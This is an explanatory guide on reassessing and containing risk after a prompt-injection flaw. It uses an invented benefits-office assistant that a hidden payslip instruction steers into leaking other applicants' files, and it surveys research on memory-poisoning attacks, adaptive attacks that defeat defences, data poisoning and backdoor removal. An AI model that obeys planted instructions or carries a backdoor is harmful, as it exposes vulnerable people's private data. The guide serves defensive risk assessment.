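In another invented example, a city benefits office uses an AI assistant to read the payslips, tenancy agreements and medical letters that arrive with each claim, summarise them for a caseworker and draft letters to applicants. The assistant's account can open all 40,000 case files. Eight months after launch, a tester hides an instruction in a payslip, and the assistant copies details from another applicant's file into a draft letter. The tester tries 100 hostile documents with different wordings, and 30 of them work.

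### Finding every claim that relied on the assumption

This step is easiest if the office wrote its assessment as a safety case, which is an assurance case arguing that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of element in a safety case: claims, which are statements that are either true or false; evidence, such as test results; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims.

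Part of the benefits office's safety case might look like this, with the effect of the finding in the last column.

| Claim | Argument and evidence | After the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot use the assistant to read other people's files | Uploaded text cannot steer it; 2,000 documents in a pilot caused no leak | False |
| Letters contain only the applicant's own details | The same pilot, and a caseworker reads every draft | Rests on the caseworker alone |
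| Summaries reflect what the documents say | Caseworkers compared 300 summaries with the originals | In doubt, because none of those documents was written to mislead |
| Only staff can log in | Login tests | Unaffected |

The finding refutes the first claim and weakens the next two. An office that looked only at the first would miss the damage to the others. *Defeater Cards* recommends starting with the claim that the finding directly challenges and then checking related claims, since one defeater can affect several claims and give rise to further defeaters. Its example is a drone that combines several sensors to spot nearby aircraft. The safety case counted the extra sensors as a backup, but when one of them is badly calibrated, combining their readings makes the errors worse.

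A safety claim can also be too broad for the evidence behind it, even when that evidence is sound. Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the model and a person gave inconsistent scores 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. The conclusion of the safety case is that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. If a bidder could raise a score by hiding an instruction in a bid, the 2.8% figure would still be correct, but it would no longer support the claim that the new process is as safe as the old one.

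Most offices have an ordinary document instead of a formal safety case. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) warns that finding which parts of an informal case a change has compromised can be very laborious and error-prone, and proposes a formal notation that lets software do it. Without that notation, someone has to read every claim and check whether it would still be true if an uploaded document could give the assistant orders, and this should be someone who didn't write the original. NIST asks organisations to involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, in regular assessments.

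### Estimating the likelihood again

The benefits office's fraud team expects about 10 hostile uploads a year. If each has probability *p* of succeeding, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 30% and *n* at 10, that is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

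| Situation | Success per attempt | At least one success a year | Files within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch assessment | 0.05% | 0.5% | 40,000 |
| After the finding | 30% | 97% | 40,000 |
| With the supplier's filter | 3% | 26% | 40,000 |
| With the filter, and access to the open case only | 3% | 26% | 1 |

At launch, the office expected one successful attack every 200 years. It should have expected three a year.

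The assessors based the launch figure on the pilot, which had no leaks in 2,000 documents. They used the rule of succession, which adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials: (0 + 1) ÷ (2,000 + 2) = 0.05%. But all 2,000 documents came from ordinary applicants, so the pilot measured how often the assistant leaks files by accident. NIST suggests basing likelihood on other sources too, including public incident reports and past uses of AI in similar settings. By those standards, published attacks on other companies' assistants were better evidence than the pilot.

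The new figures are also uncertain. Thirty successes in 100 tests are consistent with a true rate of 21% to 40%, at 95% confidence, which gives a yearly chance of 91% to 99%. The office would make the same decision at either end of that range. With the filter, three successes in 100 are consistent with a true rate of 0.6% to 8.5%, which gives a yearly chance of 6% to 59%. The office should record that range beside the 26% estimate, and the supplier will need many more tests to show that its filter works.

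Limiting the assistant to the open case, as in the last row of the table, leaves the chance of a successful attack at 26% but reduces its reach from 40,000 files to one, which the filter cannot do. That file will often be the attacker's own, because people mostly upload documents to their own claims. However, landlords, employers and former partners can put hostile text into somebody else's case through the documents they supply.

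### What the independence assumption hides

The formula assumes that each hostile upload succeeds or fails independently, but real attackers copy each other. Suppose all ten uploads in a year use the same wording, which either always works or never does. If 30% of wordings work, the chance of at least one success that year is 30% instead of 97%, but if the shared wording works, all ten attacks succeed. The expected number of successes is three a year in both cases, so an office that looks only at the chance of at least one success would think copying made it safer.

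Attackers also learn from their attempts, so the success rate rises over time. An applicant who receives a letter containing a stranger's details knows that the wording worked and can reuse it or pass it on, while one who gets an ordinary letter can try something else next month. The number of attempts may also rise. If word spreads and hostile uploads go from 10 to 100 a year, the chance of at least one success with the filter in place rises from 26% to 95%.

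The tests may not be independent either. If the tester's 100 documents were small variations on five ideas, they provide much less information than 100 unrelated attacks would, and the true range is wider than the one above. The office should ask how many different ideas the tester tried.

### Raising the estimate for a whole kind of flaw

Flaws of one kind often share a cause, so finding several should raise the estimated likelihood of more in places nobody has tested. *Argus* (2026), which describes a group of AI agents that search code for flaws, gives an example from the program DataGear. DataGear's developers had fixed one flaw, but the agents found two other working routes to the same code that reused most of the original path. This is a single case the researchers picked, but a language model that follows instructions in one document has the same weakness when it reads another.

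Suppose text can reach the benefits assistant by eight routes, including payslips, emails and web forms. The launch assessment gave each route a 5% chance of letting hidden instructions through. Testers try four of the routes and get hidden instructions through three. The rule of succession puts the chance that the next route is also flawed at (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 67%.

The rule ignores the original 5%, which is fair if that figure was a guess. If it came from real evidence, the office should combine the two. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for this, which update an earlier estimate as test results arrive. Suppose the evidence for the 5% was equivalent to testing 20 routes and finding one flawed. Adding the new results gives (1 + 3) ÷ (20 + 4), or 17%. The result depends heavily on how good the original evidence was, but even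 17% is more than three times the launch estimate.

Four routes remain untested. When each was given a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one was flawed was 19%. If we start from no earlier evidence, the chance that all four are sound is now 2/6 × 3/7 × 4/8 × 5/9, or 4%, so the chance that at least one is flawed is 96%. The fractions rise because each route found to be sound would make the next slightly more likely to be sound.

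These figures may be too high if the testers began with the routes they thought weakest. The office should also count flaws per test, not per month, because more testers will probably find more flaws even if the assistant hasn't got worse. Repairing one route is no reason to lower the estimate for the others unless the repair also removes the common cause, for example by taking away the assistant's access to other people's files.

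### Who would be harmed

At launch, the office rated a leak as moderately severe because the assessors pictured one letter going to the wrong address. The finding changes both how many people a leak could harm and the worst that could happen to any of them.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach to risk. The benefits office would therefore list the worst harms before multiplying them by a small probability. Suppose 200 of the 40,000 applicants have left a violent partner and the office keeps their new addresses secret. Harm to them would barely change an average over all applicants, because they make up only 0.5% of the files, but a leak could lead to their being killed.

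| Applicant | What goes wrong | Can money repair it? | What the office should do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone hiding from a violent partner | The partner learns the new address | No | Call on the number marked as safe and offer help with moving |
| Someone who sent a psychiatric report | A neighbour or employer reads the diagnosis | No, although compensation may help | Say exactly what leaked and to whom |
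| Someone whose bank details are on file | A thief uses them | Usually | Tell the applicant to warn the bank |
| Someone whose landlord uploads a hostile letter | The assistant reports that the tenant has moved out, and payments stop | Back payments cover the missed money but won't return a lost home | Restore the payments and decide the claim again by hand |

The fourth row involves no leak, so an assessment that considers only confidentiality would miss that applicant. Limiting which files the assistant can open would not protect the applicant either, so the risk remains even after the office restricts the assistant to the open case.

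The people who run the system may not think of all these harms. A domestic abuse charity would probably spot the address problem in minutes, and a tenants' group would know how quickly a missed payment leads to eviction. The office should ask both before it decides how severe the harms are. Some deployers have a separate legal duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

Deciding whom to tell is harder while the office doesn't know whether anyone used the flaw. It should warn the 200 people in hiding before it finds out, because they can protect themselves if they hear early, and a false alarm would harm them much less than a late warning. It should also choose the contact method carefully, since the partner could learn from a letter sent to an old address that there is something to look for. For most other applicants, it makes sense to finish the log search first, subject to any legal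 deadline, because a vague warning would give 40,000 people little to act on.

The office should also tell its caseworkers about the vulnerability at once, since they are the last to check each letter. The supplier needs the working examples, and any other city that relied on this assessment needs to know which claim failed.

### Looking back over the exposure window

The assistant had been reading uploads for eight months when the tester found the flaw. At 10 hostile uploads a year, an average of about 6.7 would have arrived in that time, so the chance that at least one succeeded is 1 − 0.7^6.7, or about 91%. If the actual number varied randomly around that average, the chance falls to 86%.

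This is a reason to investigate, but it would be wrong to report it as a finding that a leak occurred. It depends on the fraud team's guess of 10 a year and the assumption that the assistant was as easy to steer in its first month as in its eighth. If the AI developer changed the model between those months, the success rate may have been different.

The benefits office can replace the guess with a count, because it keeps every document that applicants send. It can search eight months of uploads for white text, tiny print and sentences addressed to an AI system. If it finds four hostile documents, the chance that at least one worked is 76% (1 − 0.7^4) before it looks any further. It can then check which files the assistant opened while reading each of the four, and read the letters that followed. The search can miss cleverly worded instructions, so finding none would lower the estimate, but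 not to zero.

If the documents are gone and only the logs remain, a search of the logs that finds no successful attacks still lowers the estimated risk. If the search would detect each successful attack with 80% probability, independently of the others, then finding none reduces the chance that at least one succeeded unnoticed from 91% to about 42%. That is still a high risk for the 200 people in hiding. The office should record the 80% figure and the reason for choosing it, because the result depends on it and nobody could check it later otherwise.

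Some of the harm may have come from wrong decisions rather than leaks. Caseworkers relied on the assistant's summaries for eight months, so the office should reopen the refusals and stopped payments that were influenced by a third party's document.

### Comparing the risk with the limit

Before launch, the office set two limits on yearly risk: a 1% chance that an outsider reads more than 100 files, and a 10% chance that an outsider reads any one applicant's file.

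The launch estimate of 0.5% met both limits, but the corrected estimate of 97% meets neither. The filter alone lowers it only to 26%. Restricting the assistant to the open case satisfies the first limit if the case-management system enforces the restriction and the model cannot override it.

The result is closer to the second limit. If six of the ten hostile uploads come from applicants attacking through their own claims, who would see only their own files, the other four come from third parties. The chance that at least one of those four succeeds is 1 − 0.97^4, or 11%. That is just over the limit, but the uncertainty about the filter is far larger than the difference.

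An official who wants to keep the assistant running will be tempted to find a reason to assume three third-party uploads instead of four, which would lower the result to 9%, under the 10% limit. The limit is only useful if the office follows it even when the result is inconvenient. If the office now thinks the limit was too strict, it can change it, but as a separate decision with its own reasons, preferably before anyone recalculates the risk.

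NIST lists four responses to a high-priority risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. In the benefits office, mitigating could mean having staff, rather than the assistant, read documents from third parties, and avoiding would mean switching the assistant off. Transferring usually means insurance, which would pay the office's costs but wouldn't help someone whose former partner has their address. The official responsible for the residual risk decides whether to accept it, and should see the severity table as well as the percentages.

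The record of the decision should contain:

- the claim that failed and the other claims it affected;
- the old and new estimates, with their ranges and the evidence behind them;
- the harms that money can't repair;
- the limit, and whether the system meets it;
- the name of the person who accepted or refused the risk, the date, and any conditions;
- the date or event on which the acceptance expires;
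- any disagreement among the assessors.

Offices often leave out the last item. *Defeater Cards* advises keeping rejected arguments as well as accepted ones, because a later reviewer can learn as much from the rejected ones. It also warns of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor problems but omits a serious one to make the assessment look thorough. The researchers have tried their template on two detailed case studies and a dozen further examples, but have not yet studied how other people use it.

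### Are these numbers just guesses?

Some of these numbers are guesses. Nobody counted ten hostile uploads, and the split between applicants and third parties is little more than a hunch. Gasiola and colleagues discuss a deeper objection from legal scholars, that measuring the value of a fundamental right at all may be contradictory. A calculation can compare 26% with 10%, but it can't determine how many leaked bank details are as serious as one leaked diagnosis.

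Numbers can also make it easier to mislead. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that choose their own method of calculation arrive at a lower risk category. They add that a probability means little until someone specifies the event it refers to. With the filter and the restriction in place, the benefits office could truthfully report a risk of 3% per hostile upload, 26% per year, or about 1 in 130,000 per year for the average applicant, and a supplier would probably prefer the last figure.

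The best argument for quantifying risk comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Their method multiplies how often an attack begins, the probability that it succeeds and the harm it does, using a range for each. They argue that a numerical prediction is much easier to disprove, and therefore to improve, than a prediction that risk will rise "significantly". Assessors can also use numbers to see where they disagree, and organisations can use them to enforce a limit. They cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They concede that there is little data on actual harm from AI to test their models against.

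Calling the launch risk "low" would also have been a guess, but harder to correct. The benefits office wrote down its 0.05% estimate and where it came from, so a reviewer could see that the pilot contained no hostile documents.

A rough number is often good enough for the decision. If there were only one hostile upload a year instead of ten, the corrected risk would be 30% instead of 97%, which is still far above both limits, so the office can restrict the assistant without settling how many there are. For the second limit, the decision does depend on a guess, because the risk is 6% with two third-party uploads a year and 11% with four. The office should therefore spend its time looking for evidence of how many third-party uploads to expect.

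Giving ranges, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends over single figures, reduces the danger of false confidence. So does stating how strong the knowledge behind each estimate is, a practice from *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026). The official could then see that the 30% comes from 100 tests and the 10 uploads from one conversation with the fraud team.

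When assessing harm to people's rights, the office can estimate the probability of a leak without putting a price on a leaked diagnosis. It can list severe harms separately, set a stricter limit for each, and never average them with mild ones. The office must still judge how strict the limits should be, since no formula can determine that.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 say about repeating an assessment

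Two international standards cover when to repeat an assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing their impact on people and society.

According to *8.4*, a summary by the compliance software company Cyberday, clause 8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to repeat the impact assessment at regular intervals and when significant changes are proposed or have been made. Other summaries mention only proposed changes, so an organisation seeking certification should check the standard's wording. On either reading, a flaw present from the start is not obviously a change, so an organisation could comply by waiting for the next scheduled assessment, which might be months away.

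The final draft of ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), the text of ISO/IEC 42005, has a longer list. It advises organisations to consider reassessment when there is a change in:

- the intended use or the users;
- customers' expectations;
- the system's data, complexity, type or performance;
- the environment in which it operates;
- the law, contracts, internal policies, affected parties, or places and sectors of operation.

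Discovering a vulnerability isn't on the list, although the list is explicitly open-ended. The draft also advises finishing the new assessment before making the change that triggered it. This works for a planned update but is impossible for a flaw that has been in the deployed system for eight months. The advice does apply to the repair, so the benefits office should assess the filter before relying on it.

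The draft uses "should consider", but CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's guide to the published standard, uses stronger wording, saying that reassessment "is required" after changes like these. Organisations do not need certification under this standard, so it will bind the benefits office only if a contract or the office's own policy requires it. The office can fill the gap by adding the trigger suggested earlier to its policy, so that a finding that contradicts a written assumption leads to reassessment.

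ISO/IEC 42005 is more helpful on scope. The draft allows an assessment to cover a single component but notes that a change to one component can alter the effect of the whole system. That supports a targeted reassessment, as long as someone has first traced the consequences for the whole system.

### Safety cases that keep themselves up to date

Some researchers want the safety case to change as evidence arrives, without waiting for a person to reopen it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which concerns automated vehicles, takes the strict view that an invalid safety argument should never stand after deployment. Under this rule, the benefits office would have to restrict the assistant on the day of the finding, so that a narrower safety argument holds while the assessors work.

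Lee and colleagues propose a template for systems that change often. After every update, the developer must support the claim that the system "remains acceptably safe" with a comparison to the previous version, current safety measurements and a record of who approved the release. The template would not catch the benefits office's flaw, because a payslip could steer both versions and the new one would be no worse than the old. The developer also needs to compare the new version with a fixed standard, such as the office's two limits.

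A more mathematical proposal attaches a live measurement to each claim. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, split confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 100%. With *r* results in favour and *s* against, the standard version is:

- belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
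- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

For the claim that the benefits assistant resists hidden instructions, 70 failed attacks and 30 successful ones give 69% belief, 29% disbelief and 2% uncertainty. A smaller test with the same proportions, 7 failed attacks and 3 successful ones, would leave much more uncertainty, with 58% belief, 25% disbelief and 17% uncertainty.

Herd and Heinemann then depart from ordinary statistics. Suppose the office's assistant handles 5,000 uploads correctly and then opens the wrong file once. Under the rule of succession, the estimated failure rate would be 2 ÷ 5,003, or 0.04%, which the office would hardly notice. Under their method, good results raise confidence slowly, and a violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. They tested it in simulated driving with software that detects traffic cones, counting a violation whenever the software missed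 at least half the cones within range. Confidence fell after violations and recovered slowly.

In a simulation, the researchers know where every cone is, but an office seldom has such a reliable answer to check against. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that their method depends on accurate data and well-chosen thresholds, which may take a lot of adjustment. The method also assumes that each batch of measurements is independent of the last. It does at least provide a degree of confidence, whereas most live monitoring, according to *CUBICS* (2026), reports only whether the system has broken a rule.

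Lee and colleagues describe three wider obstacles. Live systems produce more evidence than people can review, automatically rewriting a safety argument when the AI's behavior changes is computationally complex, and the field lacks common standards and tools. They suggest that language models could draft safety cases, but current research finds that the drafts are not accurate enough to use without human review.

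An office can adopt a modest version without any of this machinery. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), written about robots, lists what to specify for each assumption that an organisation monitors. For the benefits office, one entry could be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The assistant opens only the file of the case on the caseworker's screen |
| Signal | The case-management system's access log, checked after every request |
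| Threshold | One attempt to open any other file |
| Response and deadline | Software stops the assistant reading uploads within one minute |
| Who decides | The security officer confirms the event, and the head of benefits decides whether to restart |

All these methods have trouble with attacks that nobody has tried yet. Eight quiet months would have steadily raised confidence in the benefits assistant, just as the 2,000 harmless documents did before launch. To avoid repeating that mistake, the office can regularly send newly written hostile documents to a copy of the system and count the results separately from those of ordinary use.

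## Containing the danger, fixing the flaw and testing the fix

Redoing a risk assessment can take weeks, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. An organisation should therefore first limit the harm with interim controls, which are restrictions that stay in place until someone has fixed the flaw and tested the fix.

### Interim controls, from mildest to strongest

The table gives rough estimates for the housing office once it knows that hidden text in a tenant's upload can steer its assistant.

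| Control | What it costs users | How quickly it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Almost nothing | Hours | The attack is over before anyone reads the alert |
| Narrower permissions | Some requests come back empty | Minutes to hours | The attacker wants something the assistant can still reach |
| Human approval of actions | A delay for every action | About a day, if the software allows it | People approve requests out of habit |
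| Integration switched off | Staff do that task by hand | Minutes | The attacker uses another connection |
| Return to an earlier version | Newer features disappear | Minutes to days | The earlier version has the same flaw |
| Suspension | Staff do everything by hand | Minutes | There is no other way to do the work |

Monitoring is enough by itself only when the office could undo the harm. Narrower permissions usually give the most protection relative to their drawbacks, because they work no matter how the attacker words the instruction. But an assistant that can open only the record on the caseworker's screen can't tell the caseworker which flats in a block have reported damp.

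Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the agent's permission requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

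Anthropic was arguing for an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so caseworkers may take more care with real tenants. Still, assessors need evidence before they count on human approval to stop most attacks. Adding a second approver who missed dangerous commands as often as the first would raise the share refused from 13.6% to only about 25%, even if the two made their mistakes independently.

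People seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. Users of the same tool rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its requests for single actions, although they probably rejected some plans because they wanted something different. The housing office should require approval only when the assistant attempts something unusual, such as opening a second tenant's record. The request should show whose record it is and which document the assistant had just read.

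SANS's security newsletter, *NewsBites*, reports that a flaw in Asana's connection to AI tools could have let users of the project-management software see other organisations' data. Asana disabled the connection from 5 to 17 June 2025 and reset every customer's link, so users had to reconnect by hand. The feature was optional and about a month old, so probably few people depended on it yet. An office that had used such a connection for two years would find 13 days without it much harder.

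Going back to an earlier version helps only if an update introduced the flaw, because a flaw present since launch is in the earlier versions too. Going back also reopens any other flaws the supplier has fixed since that version.

### When suspension harms people

Suspending the housing assistant would slow the office down. Some caseworkers might paste tenants' letters into a public chatbot instead, which could be worse than the original flaw. Suspending other systems can injure people directly.

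Suppose a hospital uses AI to move scans that show bleeding in the brain to the top of the radiologists' list. A technician discovers that any computer on the hospital's network can reorder the list, and the repair will take 14 days. The AI speeds up treatment for about five patients a day, so suspending it during the repair would delay treatment for about 70. If an attacker scrambled the list and staff noticed within a day, about five patients would be delayed, so suspension would delay more patients even if such an attack were certain.

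The comparison changes if an attacker could push chosen patients to the bottom of the list for weeks without anyone noticing. But instead of suspending the system, the hospital can allow only the radiology department's computers to reach the list and have a radiologist glance through all the new scans every half hour. It should suspend the system only if those controls fail or an attack could do much more damage than this one.

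### Who may order it

NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook for its AI risk framework, says organisations should assign responsibility for switching a system off, keep backup systems where necessary and work out how a shutdown would affect everyone who depends on the system.

These arrangements have to be in place before anyone finds a flaw. If a researcher emails the housing office about a flaw at six on a Friday evening and only the head of housing can switch off uploads, the office may stay exposed until Monday. A workable rule would let the duty officer order any control that staff can reverse within an hour, and require a more senior person to lift it. For the hospital's list, the doctor on call should have to agree before anyone suspends the system, because suspending it is not the cautious choice there. Both organisations need named deputies, phone numbers that work at night and occasional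 rehearsals, because an untested switch may not work.

Whoever orders the control should first copy the logs, prompts and settings if that takes only minutes. NIST advises preserving material for forensic, regulatory and legal review, and a hurried rollback can overwrite it.

### Permanent fixes for each component

For ordinary software, the fix is to install the patch and then rotate credentials, which means replacing the passwords and keys that an attacker could have copied. Patching comes first because an attacker who can still get in can steal the new keys too. If an attacker is already using a stolen key, the office should cancel it at once, issue a new one, and replace that one after patching. If the attacker could have run commands on a server, rebuilding the machine from a clean copy is safer than hunting for everything they might have left behind.

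If an office's AI assistant has a memory, the office should also inspect or delete what the assistant stored during the exposure window, because closing the route an attacker used doesn't remove instructions already planted there. ChatGPT, for example, has a memory feature that carries information from one conversation to the next. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* describes how researchers at the security company Radware planted rules in that memory. ChatGPT read the rules at the start of every new conversation and kept leaking data, so the attacker didn't need to send a second email.

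For altered data, the fix is to restore a copy from before the flaw was exploitable. If the housing office goes back to its index of 31 May, it loses almost four months of legitimate changes and has to check each one before adding it again. It must also retrain any model trained on the altered data.

If a model file is suspect, the office should delete every copy and download the file again from the original publisher. It should then check the new file against a hash obtained from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who replaced the file could also have replaced a hash on that page.

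The model's learned behaviour is the hardest part to fix. Developers can train the model further or put a filter in front of it, but CSET warns that patches for machine-learning flaws often work only partly, and cost a lot of money or considerably reduce performance. It therefore expects users to have to do more of the work of reducing harm.

### Making a successful attack achieve little

In NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the designer has to limit what the model can do once someone has confused it.

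For the housing assistant, that means a separate account that can read records but not change them, access to one record at a time, and email drafts that can be sent only to addresses already on file. Ordinary software should enforce each limit, not the model's instructions.

Several tests support this approach. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) describes an AI attacker that kept revising its methods over hundreds of rounds, and covers nine defence set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it, and let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The attacker was after particular secrets that the researchers had planted, which code can look for. Code would have more trouble recognising a tenant's diagnosis that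 the model had reworded.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences and also finds that some, especially those that restrict the system around the model, still protect against adaptive attacks. Progent, one such defence, enforces rules about what an agent's tools may do. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers targeted the component that uses a language model to update the rules and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. An office that has a person write the rules avoids that weakness, but someone must then keep them up to date.

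### Why poisoned data outlives the patch

A model keeps what it learned from a poisoned document after the patch, because training on the document made tiny changes to a huge number of its parameters. Retraining without the document is affordable for a small model that a supplier has fine-tuned on a few thousand documents, but it can be extremely expensive for a large general-purpose model. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts.

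Machine unlearning is meant to adjust a trained model as though it had never seen certain data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) tests seven unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The researchers gave each method every poisoned example, which a real victim would seldom have. Even so, no method could undo every kind of poisoning the researchers tested.

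Retraining works only if the developer finds the poisoned data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained the model without some of the manipulated examples, as if they had found only those. Finding 80% of them was not enough to remove the harm. One unlearning method needed only 10% of the manipulated examples to counter a simple backdoor, but it failed completely against swapped labels and made the model noticeably less accurate overall.

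The result is less surprising given how few documents an attacker can need to create a backdoor. If an attacker plants 2,000 documents and the developer finds 80% of them, 400 remain. In experiments by Anthropic and its partners, 250 were enough to create a backdoor.

A developer can sometimes trace a strange output back to the training data that caused it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) estimates which training examples contributed most to such an output, and can start from a single affected case found after deployment. Retraining without those examples removed several kinds of poisoning. A laboratory with one inexplicable scan result would do much better to start with the examples this method identifies than with a random sample of 50,000 labels.

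### Editing a backdoor out of a model

A more recent shortcut changes the model's parameters, also called weights, directly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared the model's internal activity on prompts with and without the backdoor's trigger. The average difference gave them a "direction", a list of numbers *b* that represents the backdoor. If *b* has length 1 and *W* is a table of weights in one layer, the simplest edit is:

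*W*′ = *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*)

Multiplying the new table by *b*ᵀ gives zero, so that layer can no longer add anything in the backdoor's direction.

This simple edit also made the model less safe. The backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, and in one test, removing it raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. Kim and colleagues therefore identified four directions linked to refusal and adjusted the edit to preserve them, which cut the increase to about 6 points.

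The table shows average results for six backdoors in Gemma, a small open model from Google with four billion parameters.

| Treatment | Triggered prompts that still produce the attacker's response | Loss of general ability | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | – | – |
| Further training on clean examples | 69.3% | None | +1.4 points |
| CROW, further training that discourages sudden changes between layers | 5.0% | 14.8% | +19.8 points |
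| The adjusted edit | 1.7% | 0.5% | +4.0 points |

Further training on clean examples, the obvious remedy, left most of the backdoor working. The CROW method was effective at removing the backdoor from Gemma, though with a serious drawback, but on a second model 63% of attacks still worked after CROW was applied. Test results from one model may therefore be very weak evidence of how well a method will work on another.

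Kim and colleagues assume that the defender knows the trigger, but most victims don't. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore it, in the hope that the unknown backdoor relies on some of the same internal mechanisms and weakens too. This seems promising as research, but a hospital shouldn't rest a safety claim on it while the real trigger remains unknown.

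If the office has a clean earlier version of the model, it should return to it. If it has none, and the model matters, replacing the model with a different one is usually easier to defend than a repair nobody can verify.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the software company adds a filter for hidden instructions, then tries 100 attacks and they all fail. The true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, someone who tried 50 times would have a 78% chance of getting through at least once.

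The 3% comes from the rule of three. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3 ÷ *n* when there are more than about 30 attempts. Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

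| Attempts, none successful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

The benefits office had approved its assistant on the basis of a success rate below 0.05%. To support that figure, a tester needs about 6,000 attempts with no successes. At 30 seconds each, the attempts take 50 hours of computer time, which is practical for software but not for a person typing.

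If one attempt succeeds, the upper limit is about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the tester would need roughly 9,500 attempts to support the same claim. The supplier will want to repair whatever let the attack through. The count should then start again from zero, because the earlier attempts were made on a different system.

The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers will do. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Anthropic's coding agent with the automatic checker on. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, which suggests a success rate below 0.4%. But if repeating a scenario nearly always gives the same result, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the upper limit is about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, so the test shows how well the newer models resist attacks that weren't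 tuned against them.

Running a large number of tests matters most for behaviour that varies, such as a model's response to hostile text. Ordinary software should produce the same result on the 6,000th attempt as on the first. If the case-management system blocks every record except the one on the screen, a tester can read the rule, try each route to another record a few times and be fairly confident that the block works. The office can check a limit in code like this in an afternoon, which is another reason to prefer one.

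### Why replaying the original attack proves little

The supplier should replay the original attack, since a fix that doesn't stop it has failed. But the supplier wrote the fix with that attack in mind, and may have blocked its wording without fixing the underlying weakness. Radware's attack on ChatGPT got around protections that OpenAI had already put in place. Radware reported it in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

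In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations showed how misleading fixed tests can be. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. The originally reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero. The researchers used three kinds of automated search, which try an attack and use the result to improve it, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

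Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One simple defence marks the trusted text with special symbols, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

The results from Nasr and colleagues show that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is almost no evidence of how well a defence will resist an attacker who keeps trying. They don't show that 90% of attacks on an ordinary product will work. The researchers used more computing resources than most people attacking a housing office would, and they tested each defence alone, whereas a real product may combine several.

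### What later tests found

Later results for the best models are more encouraging, but they support the same conclusion. In *AutoDojo*'s most extreme case, a filter built to detect prompt injection blocked every fixed attack on one older model but let through 28% of adaptive attacks.

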